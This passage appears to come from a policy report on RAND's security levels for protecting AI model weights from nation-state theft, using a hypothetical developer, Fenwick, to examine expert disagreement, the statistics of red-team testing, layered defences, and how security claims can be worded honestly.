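Some descriptions of the levels omit these qualifications. RAND's introduction to the levels describes an SL5 system as "protected from" top-priority operations, though it refers readers to the full definitions. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues define SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, omitting "be claimed to" and "most". They also describe the task force's goal as "nation-state-level security". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the original definition in full, but elsewhere call the levels bundles of measures "sufficient to mitigate" the threats from each class of attacker.

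### Experts who disagree about the top levels

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On SL3, some wanted the level slightly higher or lower, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to protect against every attacker. The opposite view was that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

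Fenwick could save the enormous cost of SL5 if the optimists are right, but if the pessimists are right, it will pay that cost and still lose the weights. The benchmark lies between these views and may well be the best advice anyone could have given in 2024, but a compromise between two views isn't evidence for the middle one. RAND doesn't report how many experts held each view, or whether the government staff tended towards one of them.

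The experts also disagreed about measures that Fenwick would depend on. Some considered a limit on the rate of outgoing data incredibly useful for preventing theft, while others considered it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones contribute most to security, and that disagreement matters when Fenwick decides what to build first or what to leave out.

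Experts' opinions varied a great deal on break-ins, suppliers, human spies and hard-to-reach networks, which are the areas that most set OC5 apart, and relatively little on ordinary hacking. Experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of modern, well-run security infrastructure and of confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside special hardware while a processor is using it. But this doesn't mean they agreed that these measures would keep out a state.

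More discussion might not settle whether the evidence supports a claim of state resistance, because the best evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Advanced hacking groups also tend to stay in a network for years before anyone notices them. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate what states can do. For the same reason, Fenwick can't use the absence of known theft as evidence that its defences work.

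### What a run of passed tests shows

Red-team tests could supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose the tests are independent, the testers are as good as the state they imitate, and each test has the same chance, p, of getting the weights out. Fenwick's chance of passing n tests in a row is then (1 − p)^n.

If p is high, a long run of passes is unlikely. A common way to use this is to find the largest p that would still produce the run 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

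p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate, when no test has succeeded.

| Tests passed, with no breach | Time needed at one test a quarter | Upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 95% |
| 4 | 1 year | 53% |
| 12 | 3 years | 22% |
| 20 | 5 years | 14% |
| 59 | Almost 15 years | 5% |

After withstanding a year of the quarterly attacks that Nevo proposed, Fenwick couldn't rule out that a comparable attacker would succeed about half the time. If 20 companies each had a 53 per cent chance of being breached in any one test, about one would pass all four by luck.

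Fenwick's true breach rate might be only 1 per cent, since the bound is a limit and not an estimate. But four passes can't distinguish a company with that rate from one with a rate of 50 per cent. Twelve passes can, although they don't rule out a rate of 20 per cent.

If RAND's "likely" means better than even, Fenwick needs five passes to support it. It needs 14 to bring the upper bound below 20 per cent, the point at which RAND treats an attack as infeasible. That would take three and a half years of quarterly tests. A test that fully imitates a state attacker, with break-ins and recruited insiders, is more realistic once a year. At that rate, 14 passes would take 14 years, and by then Fenwick would have replaced nearly everything the first test covered.

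The bound also applies to only one operation. If three states each had a 22 per cent chance of success and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would steal the weights would be about 53 per cent. Fenwick would need three years of perfect results to get the same bound against three attackers that one year gives it against one.

Passed tests could still reduce the experts' disagreement, provided they agreed beforehand that the testers were a fair substitute for a state. Suppose, using invented figures, that Fenwick's defences are either strong, with a breach rate of 5 per cent, or weak, with a rate of 50 per cent. An optimist thinks the two are equally likely, while a pessimist thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the defences are strong. After four passes, the optimist should be about 93 per cent confident that they are strong and the pessimist about 59 per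 cent. After 12 passes, even the pessimist should be more than 99 per cent confident. Someone who believes that nothing can stop an OC5 operation would probably reply that Fenwick has never faced one.

### Repairs, new systems and weaker testers

Real tests break the assumptions behind the formula, mostly in ways that make passes worth less.

A repair restarts the count of passed tests. Suppose Fenwick passes three tests, then loses a dummy weight file in the fourth through the unlimited line used to monitor its power equipment. It removes the line and passes the next four tests. The line was there during the first three tests, so those passes mainly show that the testers missed it. Counting from the repair, Fenwick has four passes and an upper bound of 53 per cent. It can't include the first three because they concern a different system. The repair has probably made the building safer, but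 it may also have created a new weakness, and only further tests would show which effect is larger.

The system also changes when nothing has gone wrong. Over three years of quarterly tests, Fenwick would install new chips, rewrite the software that handles its weights and replace many of its staff. The formula treats all 12 tests as attempts on the same system, but the system tested last may have little in common with the one tested first.

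Attackers also change. Even if a defense had repeatedly withstood GPT-5.6 Sol on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, that would have been poor evidence of how it would fare against GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has the same problem because RAND's experts scored what attackers could do in 2024.

Tests by the same team aren't fully independent. If none of the testers knows how to examine a power supply, they will miss a transmitter hidden there in all twelve tests. Twelve passes would then provide about as much evidence of resistance to that attack as one. Using a different team helps, although two teams that trained at the same agency may have the same gaps.

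The most damaging problem is that the testers may be weaker than the state. Even the Pentagon's red teams struggle to imitate an advanced state. Suppose the testers have a 10 per cent chance of success in each test, while a top-priority state operation would have a 60 per cent chance. The testers would fail four times in a row about 66 per cent of the time. The upper bound would be correct for these testers but would give Fenwick almost no information about the state's chance of success.

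Giving the red team design documents, employee logins and zero-day cards reduces this gap, so passing the test is then stronger evidence of state resistance. But nobody knows how many cards would make up for a decade of preparation by an intelligence service. Fenwick could report which advantages the team had, but it couldn't use them to calculate how often a state would breach its defenses.

A breach is easier to interpret than a failed attack. If a team weaker than a state steals the dummy file using only the access its rules allow, a state could probably do it too. Testers can therefore disprove a claim of resistance much faster than they can support one.

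### Eight layers and one shared flaw

Fenwick could use its layers of defense to argue for a very low breach rate without relying on the testing record alone or waiting 15 years. It would have to show that each layer has some chance of stopping an attacker and that the layers fail independently. It could then multiply the layers' chances of failure to estimate the chance that an attacker gets through all of them.

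If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each of the eight layers that RAND requires at SL5, and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all eight is 0.5^8, or about 0.4 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the layers share a flaw that defeats them all, the total rises to about 5.4 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.004).

| Layers | All fail, if fully independent | All fail, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
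|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 29% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 11% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 5.0% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the strength of such layers or the chance of a shared flaw, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. With eight layers, a 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw makes theft about 14 times more likely. Adding another eight layers hardly helps, because the chance of theft stays above 5 per cent however many layers there are.

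RAND's definition allows for this uncertainty because it requires only that each layer be "believed to remain secure" when the others fail. RAND gives no breach rate as the basis for the number eight.

Layers of defence can also share a flaw outside their software. For example, the same contractor may have installed the locks, the cameras and the data cables, or one head of security may be able to authorise changes to every layer. The draft standard's physical limit on outgoing data is a good candidate for an independent layer, because an attacker who controls all the software still can't make the cable faster. But if the technician who maintains the cable also handles the encrypted disks, an attacker could defeat both protections by bribing one person.

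RAND advises testing each layer as though the others had failed, which is a good way to look for such connections. If a search has a 50 per cent chance of finding a shared flaw that exists, one search that finds nothing should lower the 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. Four independent searches that find nothing would lower it to 0.3 per cent. These searches would not lower the probability of a flaw that only a state would know how to find, such as a backdoor in a chip that all eight layers use.

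Fenwick would therefore probably gain more from looking for what its layers have in common than from building a ninth. It should also be wary of any claim based only on multiplying eight probabilities.

### Weak substitutes under the same name

A more practical objection is that hardly any company will build what the benchmark describes. Full isolation slows research, and strict limits on suppliers rule out much of the equipment engineers want. Companies will therefore adopt something less restrictive, call it equivalent and announce that they have reached SL5.

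RAND's published documents are flexible enough that a hurried manager could use their wording to claim a level of security the company hasn't reached. Because no single design suits every company, RAND intended its benchmarks as a starting point for companies to adapt, and accepts that the best arrangement for a particular company may differ from the list. It requires no government accreditation for the "equivalent" protection it asks for at SL5, and its requirements for a "completely isolated network" include rules for approving external connections when production depends on them.

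The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has the same difficulty. It includes private staff vetting and secure rooms approved by the company's own security chief. A developer could adopt both and truthfully say that it follows the draft, even though its vetting and buildings have less outside scrutiny than the government versions they replace.

Companies also have a motive to claim a security level they haven't met. The measures that experts expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture were among the most controversial at SL4 and SL5. In its 2025 study of governance, RAND noted that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about self-regulation. If Fenwick's rival announces SL5 after spending a tenth as much, Fenwick will find it hard to justify the cost of actually meeting SL5 to its investors.

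The best reply is that a red team's results don't depend on what a company calls its defences. If Fenwick replaced the isolated network with an ordinary one behind a very strict firewall and called this "equivalent isolation", an auditor might accept the description after reading the design. But if testers got in through the server that delivers software updates and left with the dummy file, they would show that the isolation isn't equivalent, without having to settle any argument about definitions. They would also give Fenwick a specific weakness to fix.

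This reply is strong if the test is real, but a company that replaces a strong defence with a weak one can do the same with the test. Fenwick could hire two consultants for a fortnight and call them a state-level red team. If they failed to get in, the firewall would look better than it is. If they got in, managers could say that the testers had unfair help, or leave the result out of the next announcement.

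Tests therefore answer the objection well only if Fenwick doesn't control them. Someone else has to choose the team and set the rules beforehand, and the results, including any breaches, have to reach a body that can make Fenwick withdraw its claim. Without these conditions, the objection seems right about copycat claims of SL5 from companies that want the label more than the protection.

On a harsher version of the objection, any security strong enough for OC5 would nearly shut the company down, so a company that is still competing must have settled for a substitute. RAND's 2026 design for a data centre that only runs finished models suggests this is too pessimistic for that task. Training and research are harder to secure, because hundreds of people need to experiment with the models. For that work, a sensible government would prepare for possible theft whatever the developer says, and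 an honest developer would help.

### What Fenwick could say

RAND's experts judged a list of measures and never saw Fenwick's building. To support its own claim with expert judgement, Fenwick would need experts to review the actual design, preferably including some who doubt that SL5 is possible. It could then publish their conclusion and any dissent.

Control checks support a narrower claim than state resistance. A benchmark lists only the estimated minimum for its level, so a missing measure suggests that Fenwick may fall short, but a complete set doesn't show that its defences are enough. RAND says that strength against one category of attack doesn't compensate for gaps in another. An overall score such as "95 per cent compliant" would therefore be misleading, because the missing 5 per cent could include security at the loading dock.

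Attack tests support claims only about the people, methods and dates involved. If a government-led team makes one attempt a year for three years and fails each time, its true breach rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure applies only to similar attackers working under the same rules.

| Evidence | Wording it could support | Wording it could not support |
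|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement | "Seven of the nine experts who reviewed our design think it could plausibly thwart most top-priority state operations. Two disagree." | "Experts have proved that our design is secure against states." |
| Control checks | "In March 2029 an outside assessor confirmed that every SL5 measure was in place and working, apart from the two listed here." | "We meet the SL5 benchmark, so a state cannot steal our weights." |
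| Attack tests | "From 2029 to 2031 a government-led team made three six-month attempts, with employee logins and our design documents. It did not get a dummy weight file out." | "We have defeated state-level attacks." |

If Fenwick had all three kinds of evidence, it could reasonably say that it had designed the data centre for SL5, that most reviewers found its resistance plausible, and that a capable team had failed to disprove it. It should add that it doesn't know how likely a top-priority state operation is to succeed. The statement should have an expiry date. Fenwick should withdraw it sooner if it makes a major change to the building, the staff or the software around the weights, or if testers get the file out.
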